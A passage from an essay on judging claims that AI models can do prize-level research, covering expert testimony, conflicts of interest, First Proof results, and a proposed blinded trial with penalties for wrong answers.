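A wrong answer is harder to catch when it is well written. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems in First Proof's first round, but had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". They sometimes overstated what a published theorem proves, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. OpenAI's staff first thought that their model's answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed their minds after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. An economist impressed by a model's proof should therefore wait for somebody else to check it before comparing the model to a future prize-winner.

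The tester may also have something to gain. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it published *Tyler Cowen* (2024), a page on which Cowen said that o1 seemed to have a good answer to any economics question. There is no reason to doubt he meant it, and he defended the same view at length on his own blog. But a company chooses the experts for its launch pages and is unlikely to include those who were unimpressed.

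Independent judges are becoming harder to find as AI companies hire leading researchers. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors between May and late July. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI minutes after receiving the Fields Medal. People outside the companies can be biased too, since an economist who fears being replaced has a motive to underrate a model.

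### What an expert can notice that a test can't

Still, an expert's testimony can be better evidence than a benchmark. A benchmark measures only what its designers thought to include, and they may not have anticipated a new idea. ProofCouncil's new approach to the stochastic equations problem impressed First Proof's referees, but on a pass-or-fail scale it counts the same as copying a known proof.

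Sumner's reading of o1's essay is another example. The essay blamed the unreliable link between money and prices on shifts in the velocity of money, among other causes. Velocity is total spending divided by the money supply:

$$V = \frac{PY}{M}$$

Velocity is spending divided by the money supply, so if spending is $20 trillion and the money supply is $5 trillion, velocity is 4. Saying that spending per dollar changed because velocity changed explains nothing, since the two are the same thing. Sumner saw at once that velocity was part of what needed explaining and not one of the causes, whereas a grader with a checklist might have given a mark for mentioning it.

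An expert's praise for a model's results is stronger evidence when the expert has publicly rejected similar claims before. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive presented the results of a GPT-5 literature search as ten new solutions to Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had solved ten open problems, Bloom called the results "big news" and rated them above an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem.

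It also helps if experts say in advance what would impress them. Before the second round of First Proof, Richard Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution to his problem that didn't resemble his own. Abouzaid and colleagues report that three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Without his statement, readers might have been impressed just because the proofs were correct.

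Experts are most reliable within their own narrow field. Sumner admitted that AI already impressed him greatly outside monetary economics and compared this to trusting a newspaper on every subject except the one you know.

### A fair trial

First Proof's second round is the best existing starting point for a fair trial. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level mathematics, problems missing from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers introduced stricter controls because some first-round solutions were nearly impossible to check and it was often unclear how much of the work people had done. But *First Proof* (2026) restricts the project to the last stage of research, when the question is already clear, and a test of the prize-winner claim has to cover the earlier stages too.

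Suppose 30 economists each contribute a problem from unpublished work, as physicists did for TheoPhysEval. They agree not to discuss it with any AI system that keeps their data. Each writes down a solution, how long it took, and what sort of answer would surprise them. Another economist checks the solution. In a third of the cases, participants get a precise question. In another third, they get a puzzle to turn into a question, and in the rest, they get only a topic and some data.

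The organisers run the model themselves, give it no human help, and publish every transcript, including the web pages it read. First Proof gave each system one run, but striking results are rare, so here the model gets ten attempts at each problem, 300 in total. At the rates used earlier, model A would produce about six striking results and model B one or two. If the organisers set the pass mark at four beforehand, A has an 85% chance of passing and B about 7%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic for ten attempts at the same problem, so adding problems would be more useful than adding attempts.

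A trial can also understate what a model can do. Scott Armstrong, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos, who took part in First Proof's first round, conclude in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that one prompt isn't enough. The model's developers should therefore be able to tune a harness on practice problems, as long as they hand it over before the real problems arrive and don't change it afterwards.

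For comparison, two late-stage doctoral students and one established researcher work on each problem for two weeks, with the same data, software and literature as the model. One of the students, chosen at random, also uses the model. The organisers can then compare the model's work with the unaided student's to see whether the model exceeds a student, and with the aided student's to see whether a person still adds anything. The test takes 90 people, so nobody will repeat it for every new release.

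The judges shouldn't know who wrote each paper. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Hall and Myers hid authorship in SnyderBench, and the same approach would work here if an editor put every paper in the same format. The judges should also guess which papers came from the model. If they are right 90% of the time, the blinding has failed and their marks may reflect their opinion of AI.

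Judges should mark each stage of the research separately, or excellent algebra may distract them from a dull question. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, recommend that papers disclose AI's role separately in formulating a problem, solving it, verifying the answer and explaining it to people. Judges can give a mark for each of these stages and another for the choice of question. They should check the proofs and code before judging importance, so that they don't reward a false theorem because it seems important.

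Wrong answers should lose points. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining a problem 0, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. This rewards a model for declining problems it would probably get wrong, and admitting when one is stuck is a large part of what makes a colleague's work usable.

Financial conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. First Proof's contributors promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026, but the project accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The donations pay for things like problems and referees, but not editors or directors. That seems a reasonable compromise, since expert time is expensive and the companies have most of the money.

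### Why no short trial can settle the whole claim

A model that beat every student in this trial would have met most of the criteria in the table at the start of this section, but its results wouldn't have shown that such performances lead to prize-level work.

Major prizes are so rare that even a very good early sign predicts them badly. Suppose one in 1,000 doctoral graduates eventually wins one. Suppose every future winner had an evening like the one in the economist's story while a student, and only 2% of other students did. Among 1,000 graduates, one future winner and about 20 others would have had such an evening, so a student who had one would have less than a 5% chance of winning. For models, nobody knows either rate, because nobody has followed a model's early results for long enough.

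Prizes also lag behind the work they reward, even when they go to single articles. The 2026 winners listed on the American Economic Association's *AEJ Best Paper Awards* page appeared in print between February 2023 and April 2025. The Clark Medal takes longer because it rewards a body of work, in which one paper often supplies the method for the next and other economists have had time to use both. Thirty unrelated problems can't show whether a model would build such a body of work, however well it solves them.

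In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that people and AI working together would make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). By May 2027 there may well be a candidate, but scientists will probably still be arguing about whether it deserves a Nobel. Even if it does, a joint discovery wouldn't show that the AI works like a prize-winner, because the people may have chosen the question.

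The organisers of a trial could still keep all the papers and check after two, five and ten years which results other economists had used and which had turned out to be wrong. The model will be obsolete by then, so the answer will matter little for judging it. But if the judges' original marks predicted which ideas lasted, economists could put much more trust in similar marks for the models of 2036.
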